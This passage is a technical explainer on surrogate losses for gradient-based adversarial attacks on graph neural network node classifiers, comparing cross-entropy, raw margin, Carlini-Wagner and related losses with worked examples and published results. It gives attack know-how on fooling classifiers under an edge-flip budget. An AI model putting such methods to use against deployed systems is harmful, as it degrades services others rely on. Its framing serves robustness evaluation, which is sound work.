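# Surrogate loss functions for adversarial attacks on node classifiers: cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner margin and boundary-focused losses

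## Attacking many node predictions with one limited budget

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to the model's input that makes its output wrong. Graph neural networks (GNNs), like image classifiers, are vulnerable to these attacks. A GNN classifies the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, using each node's own features and those passed along edges from its neighbours. An attacker who adds or removes a few edges can therefore change the predictions for many nodes. To find the most damaging edge changes, attackers usually follow gradients, which requires a function that changes smoothly as the predictions get worse. Accuracy does not, so they maximise a differentiable substitute called a surrogate loss.

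For an attack on a single node, cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is often good enough. The choice of loss matters more when thousands of nodes share one small budget of edge changes, because it also determines which nodes the attacker targets. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared seven losses in this setting and sorted them into three groups by which nodes they direct the attack towards. They found that the better losses could double the strength of an attack.

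### Margins and accuracy

For each input, a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, which is also the class with the highest probability. How securely it gets an input right depends on the gap between the true class, y, and the strongest rival. Measured in logits, this gap is the logit margin m. Measured in probabilities, it is the confidence margin ψ:

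m = z_y − (highest z_c among the other classes)

ψ = p_y − (highest p_c among the other classes)

Both margins are positive for a correct prediction, negative for a wrong one and zero on the decision boundary. The logit margin m can take any value, while ψ lies between −1 and 1. With two classes, the probability of the true class is 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and ψ equals tanh(m/2), so ψ changes little once the logit margin is large. For example, raising m from 4 to 6 raises ψ only from 0.964 to 0.995.

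Take five nodes in a two-class problem:

| Node | Logit margin m | True-class probability | Confidence margin ψ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0.05 | −0.91 | wrong |
| B | −0.5 | 0.38 | −0.24 | wrong |
| C | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | right |
| D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.64 | right |
| E | 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | right |

Before the attack, the classifier already gets A badly wrong and B narrowly wrong, so accuracy starts at 60%. The 0/1 loss is 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one. Its average is always one minus the accuracy, which gives 0.4 here.

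An attacker would like to maximise that average, but its gradient doesn't show which changes to the graph would help. If a slight change lowers C's margin from 0.2 to 0.1, or even to 0.01, accuracy stays at 60%. Once the margin turns negative, accuracy drops to 40%, and lowering the margin further has no effect. The derivative is therefore zero on both sides of the boundary and undefined at the boundary itself. Ordinary training has the same problem, and Grosse justifies using a surrogate loss there in *Lecture 1, Part 3* by noting that the gradient of the classification error "is zero almost everywhere".

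### How a graph neural network classifies nodes

Node classification usually concerns one large graph in which some nodes have known labels and the model predicts the rest. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) gives the examples of predicting a protein's role in an interaction graph and a paper's topic in a citation network. In the adjacency matrix A, the entry Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, X, holds the node features.

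The standard GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. In each layer, every node takes a weighted sum of its own representation and those of its neighbours, and the network then multiplies the result by a matrix of trained weights. With two layers, the class probabilities are

softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₁ ) · W₂ )

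Here W₁ and W₂ are the trained weights, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Â is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself and each entry scaled down according to how many edges its two nodes have.

An image classifier processes each image separately, whereas a GCN combines information across nodes when it multiplies by Â. With two layers, a single new edge can change the logits of any node within two steps of either end. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can therefore cause one node to be misclassified by manipulating another. The same edge may also help the attack at some nodes and hurt it at others.

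### The attack problem

A local attack targets one node, while a global attack targets all nodes, or a large share of them, with one shared budget. Nettack, the method of Zügner and colleagues, is a local attack that looks for the changes that raise the log-probability of some wrong class furthest above that of the original class at one chosen node. Each target of a local attack has its own budget, as each image does in an attack on an image classifier. In a global attack, changing an edge to affect one node leaves less of the budget for the others.

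The budget Δ is the number of edges the attacker may add or remove. Researchers often state it as a fraction ε of all edges, since the effect of a fixed number of changes depends on the size of the graph. Cora ML, a citation graph common in this research, has 2,810 nodes, and its adjacency matrix has 15,962 nonzero entries, two for each undirected edge. With ε = 0.01, the attacker can change about 80 edges. These have at most 160 endpoints, so the great majority of nodes have no changed edge.

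Attacks also differ in when the attacker changes the graph. Evasion attacks change it after training, when the model's weights are fixed, while poisoning attacks change it before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Zügner and colleagues consider poisoning more realistic for node classification because the nodes to be classified are usually already in the graph during training. Poisoning is also harder to compute, since every candidate change results in a newly trained model. Geisler and colleagues concentrate on evasion.

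They also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the graph, the labels and the model's weights and can compute gradients through the model. Few real attackers know that much, so the assumption is useful mainly to a defender who wants to estimate the worst case. An attacker without access to the weights can train a substitute network on the same data and compute the attack on that network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls this setting gray-box. The substitute is known as a surrogate model, which is unrelated to a surrogate loss, and an attack may use either one without the other.

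For a global evasion attack on the edges, the problem is then

maximise L( f(Ã, X) ) over all graphs Ã with ‖Ã − A‖₀ ≤ Δ

where f is the trained GNN, L is the loss averaged over the attacked nodes, and ‖Ã − A‖₀ counts the entries in which the new adjacency matrix differs from the old one. In an undirected graph every edge fills two mirror-image entries, and attackers commonly count the pair as one change. Ideally L is the 0/1 loss. Even then, nobody could solve the problem by trying all the options: Cora ML has almost four million pairs of nodes, any 80 of which the attacker might choose. Gradient methods replace L with a surrogate L′ and use its slope to guess which pairs are worth changing.

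### What a single edge contributes

An absent edge has no obvious gradient. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, dealt with this by attaching a coefficient to every pair of nodes, 1 where there is an edge and 0 where there is none. The coefficients are just the entries of the adjacency matrix, so the network's output stays the same, but the loss now has a derivative for every possible edge, existing or not. By the chain rule, that derivative is a sum over the attacked nodes v:

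∂L′/∂Aᵢⱼ = Σᵥ (∂L′/∂zᵥ) · (∂zᵥ/∂Aᵢⱼ)

Here zᵥ is the list of logits of node v. The factor ∂zᵥ/∂Aᵢⱼ is how those logits respond to the edge, which depends on the trained network and the current graph. The attacker's choice of loss enters only through ∂L′/∂zᵥ, which is how the loss responds to the logits.

With two classes, the usual losses depend on a node's logits only through its margin, and the formula becomes

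∂L′/∂Aᵢⱼ = Σᵥ wᵥ · (−∂mᵥ/∂Aᵢⱼ), with wᵥ = −∂L′/∂mᵥ

The weight wᵥ is the increase in the surrogate loss per unit decrease in node v's margin. If the sum contains only one node, its weight multiplies every edge's score equally, so any loss with a positive weight ranks the edges in the same order. This is why the choice of loss matters so little in local attacks, although with more than two classes, losses can also differ in which rival class they promote. With several nodes, the weights determine how much each node's margin affects the ranking.

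Suppose that adding a certain edge would lower C's margin by 0.3 and raise E's by 0.4, and that both margins change linearly as the edge is added. The derivative of the loss with respect to the edge is then 0.3 times C's weight minus 0.4 times E's weight. If the loss weights the two nodes equally, the derivative is negative and the attacker leaves the edge out. If C has twice E's weight, the derivative is positive, which favours adding the edge. Adding it would take C's margin from 0.2 to −0.1 and leave E correct with a margin of 4.4, so accuracy would fall from 60% to 40%.

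### From signed gradient steps to greedy edge flips

The simplest way to turn such gradients into an attack goes back to images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the model's training loss on image x, and ε is here the most that any pixel may change, not a fraction of edges. The formula follows from treating the loss as linear. If every pixel has its own limit and contributes independently, the attacker does best to move each one as far as allowed in the direction that raises the loss, even if its contribution is small. Many tiny shifts then add up to a large effect. The step is exactly the worst case for logistic regression but an approximation for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the approximation by arguing that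 deep networks behave in a largely linear way. With ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that the method is designed for speed rather than for the smallest possible change, and that several smaller steps work better than one large one.

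A signed step makes little sense for a graph. It would change every entry of the adjacency matrix by a small amount, but an edge is either present or absent, and the budget limits how many entries change, not how far each one moves. The attacker therefore uses the size of the gradient, which FGSM discards, to choose which edge to flip, and the sign to check whether the flip is worth making. It is worth making only if the derivative is positive for an absent edge or negative for an existing one. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) expresses this by multiplying the gradient by 1 − 2Aᵢⱼ, which is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for an existing one. The most promising flip is the one with the largest product.

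The resulting attack, greedy FGSM, runs as follows:

1. Run the GNN on the current graph and compute the derivative of the surrogate loss for every pair of nodes.
2. Multiply each derivative by 1 − 2Aᵢⱼ and flip the pair with the largest result, adding the edge if it is absent and deleting it if it is present.
3. Start again from the changed graph, and stop after Δ flips.

Dai and colleagues introduced this kind of attack as GradArgmax, and Geisler and colleagues used a closely related attack, with one flip per round, for their global attacks. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (2023) keeps the loop but computes the loss only on target nodes that a separate procedure has selected, so the loss only partly determines where the budget goes.

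Recomputing the gradient matters because each flip changes the neighbourhoods through which later edges act. It also changes the nodes' margins, and therefore their weights. If the attacker has just pushed C across the boundary, one loss may still reward lowering C's margin further, while another drops C from the sum, so the next flip can target D.

Each round of the procedure needs a derivative for every pair of nodes, so memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues estimate that attacking the full matrix for PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 nodes, takes around 20 gigabytes. The derivative also describes an infinitesimal change in an edge's weight, while a flip changes the weight by a whole unit, so flipping the edge that looks best may do less damage than the derivative predicts. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues,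 2019) instead lets edge changes take fractional values during the search, an approach known as projected gradient descent (PGD). Neither method guarantees the best set of edges. A model's accuracy after an attack, called its adversarial accuracy, is therefore only an upper bound on its accuracy against a perfect attacker, and a weak surrogate loss can make a fragile model look robust.

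## Cross-entropy and the raw margin: losses that keep attacking misclassified nodes

Many of the first global attacks on GNNs maximised the average cross-entropy (CE) of the attacked nodes. Training lowers the cross-entropy of a model's predictions, so an attacker can try to undo the training by raising it. An even simpler choice is the raw margin loss, the logit margin with its sign reversed. Geisler and colleagues put both in the group of losses that reward low margins. With either loss, the attacker still gains by lowering the margin of a node that is already misclassified, which leaves less of a shared budget for other nodes.

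### Formulas and gradients

For a node with true class y, the two losses are

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

raw margin loss = −m = (highest z_c among the other classes) − z_y

Cross-entropy is zero when the model gives the true class a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The raw margin loss has no upper limit either.

The derivative with respect to the true class's logit, z_y, gives the effect of lowering that logit. In CE, the term −z_y contributes −1. The derivative of the logarithm is exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is p_y itself. The results are

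∂CE/∂z_y = −(1 − p_y)

∂(−m)/∂z_y = −1

Both losses have a negative derivative with respect to z_y, so the attacker raises either one by lowering z_y. Only the CE derivative includes the factor 1 − p_y, the total probability the model gives to the wrong classes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show that the CE gradient weights each wrong class's logit in proportion to its probability. Among the wrong classes, only the one with the highest logit affects the raw margin. Croce and Hein call the raw margin the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, but in graph attacks that name usually means a version that stops at the decision boundary.

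With two classes, a node's weight in the edge gradient is 1 − p_y for CE and 1 for the raw margin. For the five example nodes, this gives:

| Node | Logit margin m | Prediction | CE | CE weight | Raw margin loss | Raw margin weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | wrong | 3.05 | 0.95 | 3 | 1 |
| B | −0.5 | wrong | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | right | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.2 | 1 |
| D | 1.5 | right | 0.20 | 0.18 | −1.5 | 1 |
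| E | 4 | right | 0.02 | 0.02 | −4 | 1 |

Under CE, A gets the largest weight, and A and B together get 71% of the total, although lowering their margins further cannot reduce accuracy. Under the raw margin, they get 40%, which is their share of the nodes.

Suppose that one new edge would lower A's margin by 0.5, another would lower C's by 0.5, and neither would affect any other node. Under CE the first edge scores 0.48 and the second 0.23, so greedy FGSM adds the first. A's margin drops to −3.5, but accuracy stays at 60% because A was already misclassified. The second edge would have lowered C's margin to −0.3 and accuracy to 40%. For FGSM to choose it, the second edge would have to lower C's margin more than twice as much as the first lowers A's. Under the raw margin the two edges tie, so FGSM would still choose the first if it lowered A's margin even slightly more than the second lowered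 C's.

The flip also raises A's CE weight from 0.95 to 0.97, so A is a slightly stronger candidate in the next round. The change is larger for a node that has just crossed the boundary. If C's margin falls from 0.2 to −0.8, its weight rises from 0.45 to 0.69, just when the attacker should stop targeting it. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "vicious cycle" and proposes a different loss for poisoning attacks.

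CE is better than the raw margin on correctly classified nodes. It gives node C 25 times the weight of E, so an attacker using CE mostly ignores nodes that are too secure to flip. The raw margin weights C and E equally, so the attacker can waste edges on very secure nodes as well as on nodes the model already gets wrong. The two losses are nearly the same for badly misclassified nodes, because CE approaches −m as the margin m becomes very negative.

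With more than two classes, the CE derivative is not always larger for misclassified nodes than for correctly classified ones, because it depends on p_y and not on the margin. A node with probabilities of 0.30 for the true class and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 for the others is classified correctly, yet its derivative has size 0.70. The derivative is smaller, at 0.55, for a misclassified node with 0.45 for the true class and 0.55 for another class. Still, the largest derivatives belong to nodes whose true class has almost no probability, all of which are misclassified.

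### Good for training, misleading for attacks

The same weighting is useful in training. As Liu and colleagues point out, the larger gradients on low-confidence nodes lead the model to fit those nodes first. This makes sense when the model can still correct its mistakes. An attacker maximizes the loss instead of minimizing it, and gains no additional errors from nodes that are already misclassified.

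A low average CE guarantees a low error rate. If the model gets a node wrong, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the node's CE is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The error rate therefore can't exceed the average CE divided by 0.69. A model with an average CE of 0.069, for example, gets at most 10% of its predictions wrong. A high average CE doesn't guarantee a high error rate, because a few nodes with very large losses can produce it.

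The five nodes show how far the average loss and accuracy can diverge:

| Change to the nodes | Average CE | Average raw margin loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | −0.44 | 60% |
| C's margin falls to −0.1 | 1.00 | −0.38 | 40% |
| A's margin falls to −10 | 2.36 | 0.96 | 60% |
| A's margin falls to −10 and B's rises to 0.5 | 2.26 | 0.76 | 80% |

The only change that helps the attacker barely affects either loss. Pushing A further down more than doubles the average CE without causing any new errors. In the last row, both losses are far above their starting values even though the model has become more accurate.

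### Separate and shared budgets

Continuing to attack misclassified nodes does little harm when each target has its own budget, as in attacks on images and local attacks on graphs. Once the prediction is wrong the attack has succeeded, and making it more wrong takes no budget from other targets. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes GradArgmax as maximising the CE of a single target node. Nettack's objective amounts to a raw margin because, as Zügner and colleagues note, the softmax denominators cancel in a difference between two log-probabilities. Geisler and colleagues themselves use a plain logit margin for their local attacks, "since we only have a local budget".

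CE can fail on single images too, but for a different reason. When p_y is very close to 1, the factor 1 − p_y is so small that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving the attacker no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this in a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so the attack achieved little. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much more effective. The raw margin keeps a derivative of size 1 however confident the model is. It was the stronger loss in Croce and Hein's tests on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attack, where every image had its own budget. Their most successful version of standard PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with CE and 50.42% with the raw margin. In a global attack on a graph, a small weight on very confident nodes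 is mostly an advantage, since those nodes usually take the most changes to flip.

When all nodes share one budget, an attack can waste much of it on nodes that are already misclassified. The standard GCN that Geisler and colleagues attacked on Cora ML classifies about 83% of the test nodes correctly. If that rate holds for the whole graph, the model gets nearly 500 nodes wrong before the attack, about six for each of the 80 or so edge changes in a 1% budget. The attacker could use the entire budget on these nodes and cause no new errors. The waste is less serious with a larger budget, because there are edge changes left for other nodes.

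CE can still be effective as an attack loss. Xu and colleagues summed it over all nodes and optimised it with PGD under a single budget of 5% of the edges. The error rate of a GCN rose from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora, another version of the citation graph, and from 28.9% to 36.0% on Citeseer, a citation graph of similar size. Three parts of their set-up probably helped. The budget was five times the 1% in the example above. They also replaced the true labels with the predictions of a separately trained model. Most nodes start out correctly classified by those labels, so there are fewer wrong predictions for CE to favour at first. Finally, PGD ends by sampling several candidate graphs from the fractional edge changes, and Xu and colleagues kept the one with the most misclassified nodes rather than the one with the highest loss.

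### Which nodes the attacker reaches on PubMed

To see where the budget goes, Geisler and colleagues used a single-layer GCN on a directed graph, so that each changed edge belongs to one attacked node. With one layer, a node receives features only from its direct neighbours, and a new directed edge from j to i passes j's features to i but not i's features to j. The attacked nodes are therefore those at the receiving ends of the changed edges.

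They attacked PubMed in this way with a budget of 1% of the edges, and compared the confidence margins of the attacked nodes with those of all test nodes. With CE, a large part of the budget went to nodes whose margins were negative before the attack. This is direct evidence that the weighting matters in practice as well as in the five-node calculation. The edge gradient also depends on how strongly each node's logits respond to an edge, so large responses among correctly classified nodes could have outweighed the bias of the loss, but they did not on PubMed.

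The pattern also held on Cora ML, Citeseer and a citation graph with about 169,000 nodes, and it was clearest for very small budgets. On Citeseer, with a budget of 0.1% of the edges, the attacked nodes were so concentrated at ψ = −1 that the method for drawing a smooth distribution failed. A margin of −1 means that the model assigns all its probability to a wrong class. The CE weight is highest for these nodes, although an attacker who wants to lower accuracy has no reason to attack them.

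### Rising loss and recovering accuracy

Geisler and colleagues began to study surrogate losses because they saw that CE could rise considerably during an attack while accuracy stayed the same or even improved. They recorded both quantities during PGD attacks on the one-layer, directed model, again with 1% of the edges. CE rose throughout, while accuracy fell in the first steps and then climbed back almost to its value before the attack. On Cora ML, accuracy moved by less than two percentage points over the whole run.

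An attacker watching only the loss would think the attack was progressing steadily. If they chose the graph with the highest cross-entropy, they would reject an earlier graph that did more damage.

The recovery probably comes from how PGD allocates its budget. Once its fractional edge changes fill the budget, an edge can gain weight only if others lose it. Early in the attack, some of the weight goes to edges that push nodes like C across the boundary. As the attack continues, edges at nodes like A have larger CE gradients and take up more of the budget. C then returns to the correct side, but the fall in A's margin adds more CE than C's return removes. Greedy FGSM seldom reverses an edge flip, so the same bias mainly produces flips that achieve nothing.

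Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, had already reported a gap between loss and accuracy in a different kind of attack. They picked 1% of the nodes with a score based on random walks through the graph and changed those nodes' features, without access to the model's weights or predictions. On Citeseer, the CE of a GCN rose almost in proportion to the strength of the changes, but accuracy soon stopped falling. A corrected score, which avoided picking nodes close to one another, raised CE the least of all the methods compared but lowered accuracy the most when the changes were strong.

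Ma and colleagues explained the gap by diminishing returns: if changing one node flips the predictions around it, changing a second node nearby adds few errors. Geisler and colleagues consider this largely unrelated to their own finding, which concerns edge changes used on nodes that were misclassified from the start. The causes differ, but in both cases the loss can keep growing at nodes the model already misclassifies. The loss in Ma and colleagues' theoretical analysis is an extreme example because it equals −m for a wrong prediction and zero for a right one, so correctly classified nodes contribute nothing to its gradient.

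Most research on GNNs uses undirected graphs and models with two or three layers. Geisler and colleagues found the same mismatch between CE and accuracy there, but slightly weaker. An undirected edge affects both of its ends, and further layers spread the effect, so an edge chosen for its effect on one node may also push another across the boundary. This spillover makes every loss less precise, including those designed to concentrate on the boundary, so the attacked nodes include more confident ones. The one-layer model is also less accurate before the attack. On Cora ML it classifies only about 64% of the nodes correctly, compared with about 83% for the standard GCN, so an attacker using CE has roughly twice as many misclassified nodes to waste edges on.

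## The Carlini-Wagner margin and other losses that favour confident nodes

An attacker can avoid wasting edges on misclassified nodes by choosing a loss that stops growing once a prediction is wrong. The best-known example is the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which cuts off the raw margin at the decision boundary. It comes from attacks on single images, where margin losses often do more damage than cross-entropy (CE). But it gives every correctly classified node the same weight, so when nodes share a budget, much of it can go to nodes that are too confident to flip.

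### The smallest change to an image

Carlini and Wagner were solving a different problem from a global attack on a graph. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they set no budget. They looked for the smallest change δ that makes a network assign an image x to a chosen wrong class t. Since this yes-or-no condition has no useful gradient, they replaced it with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the network predicts t, and minimised

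‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and the constant c sets how much reaching class t matters compared with keeping the change small.

They tried seven candidates for f on 1,000 test cases from MNIST, using a binary search to find a good value of c for each case. One candidate was based on CE, and most of the others on margins between logits or between probabilities. The most effective was a logit margin with a cut-off:

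f = max( (highest z_c among the classes other than t) − z_t, 0 )

With a randomly chosen target class, both this margin and CE always succeeded, but CE needed changes about 25% larger. Two candidate losses that measured the margin in probabilities succeeded in only 44% of cases in the set-up that Carlini and Wagner later used.

Carlini and Wagner traced CE's poor result to the constant c. The average CE gradient was about one millionth at the original image but one half at the nearest adversarial image. The attack can't move away from the original image unless c is huge, but once it has moved, the gradient grows so much that it goes straight towards class t, regardless of the size of the change. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a loss based on them can use a single value of c throughout.

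The cut-off at zero also suits this search. Once the network predicts t, f is flat and only ‖δ‖ still has a gradient, so further steps shrink δ. An attack with a fixed budget has no ‖δ‖ term, so the cut-off matters only when the rest of the budget could be used to change other predictions.

In the final version of the loss, Carlini and Wagner replaced the zero with −κ, where κ is the lead that class t must have over every other class before the loss stops falling. They normally set κ to 0, which is just enough for misclassification. They used larger values, which produce more confident errors, to test whether adversarial images made for an undefended network would also fool a defended one.

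### The version for graphs

Xu and colleagues adapted the loss to graphs. Their attack has no target class, so it compares the true class with its strongest rival. In terms of the logit margin m, and with the sign reversed so that the attacker maximises it, the loss for one node is min(−m, κ). Xu and colleagues allow any κ from zero upwards. Geisler and colleagues set it to zero, which gives the form

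CW = min(−m, 0)

The parameter κ determines when the attacker stops trying to lower a node's margin. With κ = 0, nodes A and B from the five-node example have no weight because the model already misclassifies them. With κ = 1, B would keep its full weight until its margin fell from −0.5 to −1, while A, at −3, would still have none. If κ grows without limit, the loss becomes the raw margin.

Xu and colleagues' formula uses probabilities, while Geisler and colleagues use logits. The choice makes little difference when attacking a single image, but it matters when nodes share a budget. With two classes and true-class probability p, a correctly classified node has a weight of 2p(1 − p) in the probability version, which is 0.50 for node C and 0.04 for node E. In the logit version, both have a weight of 1. The probability version therefore directs the attack towards nodes near the decision boundary,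 and the logit version's weaknesses don't necessarily apply to it.

In the PGD tests by Xu and colleagues, the CW loss did about as well as CE. The GCN's error rate with CW was 0.2 percentage points lower than with CE on Cora and 1.1 points higher on Citeseer.

Other researchers use the name for different losses:

| Loss to maximise | Who calls it a Carlini-Wagner loss | Nodes with nonzero weight |
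|---|---|---|
| −m | Croce and Hein | all |
| min(−m, 0) | Geisler and colleagues | correctly classified |
| max(−m, 0) | Ma and colleagues | misclassified |

Geisler and colleagues describe the loss of Ma and colleagues as the raw margin, but the printed formula takes the highest logit over all classes, including the true one. This gives only the half of the raw margin that min(−m, 0) leaves out, so an attacker who confused the two halves would target the wrong nodes.

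### Why margins often beat cross-entropy on a single image

For a single image, the CW loss and the raw margin have the same gradient until the prediction becomes wrong, so they have the same two advantages over CE.

One is that, as with the raw margin, its gradient doesn't fade on very confident predictions, whereas the computer can round CE's gradient to zero. Croce and Hein attribute the rounding to single-precision arithmetic, which can't represent numbers much smaller than 2⁻¹²⁷. The probability of a wrong class falls below that limit when its logit is about 88 lower than the true class's.

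The other advantage appears only with three or more classes. CE depends only on the probability of the true class, whereas the prediction depends on how that probability compares with that of the most probable other class. A CE below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction. With K classes, a CE above log K guarantees a wrong one, because the true class then has a probability below 1/K. Between these limits, the prediction can be right or wrong. With two classes the limits coincide, so an attacker who finds the highest possible CE for an image will find an error if one exists. With ten classes the limits are 0.69 and 2.30.

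*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a problem this gap can cause. Suppose there are ten classes, and one change to an image gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still right, but CE is 2.21. Another change gives the true class 0.49 and one rival 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but CE is only 0.71. An attacker maximising CE would choose the first change and miss the error. As the number of classes grows, the CE of the correct prediction in this example can grow without limit.

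CE can mislead an attacker even when the classifier is linear. Suppose that class 1 is the true class, the attacker can choose any δ between −1 and 1, and the three logits are

z₁ = 0, z₂ = 0.2δ − 0.1, z₃ = −2δ − 2.1

| δ | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | CE | Logit margin m | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.97 | 0.1 | right |
| 0 (no attack) | 0 | −0.1 | −2.1 | 0.71 | 0.1 | right |
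| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −4.1 | 0.75 | −0.1 | wrong |

At the start, class 2 is the closest rival, with a probability of 0.45, while class 3 has only 0.06. But the logit of class 3 responds ten times as strongly to δ, and in the opposite direction. The derivative of CE is 0.45 × 0.2 − 0.06 × 2, or about −0.03, so an attacker using CE moves towards δ = −1. There, both rivals come close to the true class but neither overtakes it. A more thorough search wouldn't help, because CE is highest at δ = −1. The margin loss depends on only one rival at the start, class 2, so its derivative is 0.2 and the attacker moves to δ = 1, where the node is misclassified.

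Robey and colleagues prove that this advantage holds for any classifier. If the highest value of −m that the attacker can reach is positive, the change that reaches it causes an error; otherwise, no allowed change does. The result assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network can't guarantee.

One reason margin attacks may fail is that the closest rival class at the start isn't always the easiest to reach. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Stronger and Transferable Node Injection Attacks*, studied this in attacks that add new nodes to a graph and choose their features. Replacing CE with a margin loss made the attack more than 1.3% stronger on Citeseer, but they noted that a margin attack can follow the rival that gains fastest near the starting point when another class would be easier to reach further away. To explore more directions, they added a term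 in the early steps that pushes the model's outputs away from their starting values. Robey and colleagues instead run a separate margin attack towards each wrong class and keep the most successful, which takes more computation as the number of classes grows.

### Margin losses in current image tests

Margin losses are now standard in tests of image classifiers. AutoAttack, the widely used set of four attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, includes a margin loss called the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

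DLR = −m / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

DLR divides by the gap between two logits, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. For example, if the true class has a logit of 3 and the others have 2 and 0, DLR is −1/3. Multiplying all three by 100 leaves DLR unchanged, but it raises the true class's probability from 0.71 to almost exactly 1, where the CE gradient vanishes. DLR is still negative for correct predictions and zero or positive for errors, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) notes.

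DLR was the best loss on average in Croce and Hein's version of PGD, although it could do badly on classifiers whose output changes in jumps. They still saw a use for CE against randomised defences. One misclassification may not be enough to defeat these, so it helps to make the model as unsure of the true class as possible.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, returned to margins measured in probabilities. Their loss is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus that of the true class, or −ψ. They compared it with three older losses on 29 image classifiers trained to resist attacks, using PGD with 100 steps. The average accuracies after the attack were:

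| Dataset | Models | CE | DLR | Raw logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.5% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 41.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% | 37.7% |
| ImageNet | 11 | 56.7% | 56.3% | 55.6% | 54.3% |

The probability margin was the strongest loss on every model. A two-stage attack using it was almost as strong as the full AutoAttack and took about 3% of the running time. The advantage of the logit margin over CE was less consistent. On ImageNet, CE lowered accuracy more than the logit margin did on three of the 11 models, and more than DLR did on eight. Much of the average difference between CE and the logit margin on ImageNet comes from one model, whose accuracy was 67.6% after the CE attack and 59.8% after the logit margin attack.

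These results seem to contradict those of Carlini and Wagner, whose probability margins often failed. The results probably differ because the attacks use the gradient differently. Carlini and Wagner weighed the loss against the size of the change, so a tiny gradient at the original image could stop the attack from moving. Xie and colleagues used only the gradient's sign to take each step, so the gradient's size didn't matter unless it was rounded to zero.

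### The CW loss with a shared budget

Unlike these image attacks, a global attack on a graph has to choose between nodes that are easy to flip and nodes that are hard to flip. For the five example nodes, the CW loss gives a weight of 0 to A and B, which are already misclassified, and a weight of 1 to C, D and E. This stops misclassified nodes from influencing the attack, but it doesn't favour C, which has a margin of only 0.2, over E, which has a margin of 4.

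Greedy FGSM then chooses the edge that most lowers the margin of a correctly classified node, which may well be a confident node. In a GCN, for instance, a new edge usually has more effect on a node with few neighbours, and the GCN can still classify such a node with high confidence.

Suppose that each new edge at C lowers its margin by 0.3, each one at D by 0.4 and each one at E by 0.6, without affecting any other node. The attacker can add five edges. With the CW loss, FGSM adds all five at E:

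| Where the five edges go | Margins of C, D and E afterwards | Average CW loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.2, 1.5, 4 | −1.14 | 60% |
| All five at E | 0.2, 1.5, 1 | −0.54 | 60% |
| One at C, four at D | −0.1, −0.1, 4 | −0.80 | 20% |

The attacker has used the whole budget without causing an error, even though five edges were enough to flip both C and D. Putting all five edges at E gives the highest CW loss possible with this budget, so the greedy search did not cause the failure. Geisler and colleagues describe the same worst case, in which the attacker uses the whole budget on confident nodes and flips none of them.

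The example also shows why Geisler and colleagues count CW among the losses that focus on high-confidence nodes, even though it weights all correctly classified nodes equally. Flipping C can raise the total loss by only 0.2, because C's loss stops rising once C is misclassified, while lowering E's margin can raise the total by up to 4. Most of the increase available to the attacker therefore comes from confident nodes.

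### NCE and the ELU margin

Geisler and colleagues tested two other losses in this group. The first, which they call NCE, is the log-probability of the strongest wrong class:

NCE = log( highest p_c among the classes other than y )

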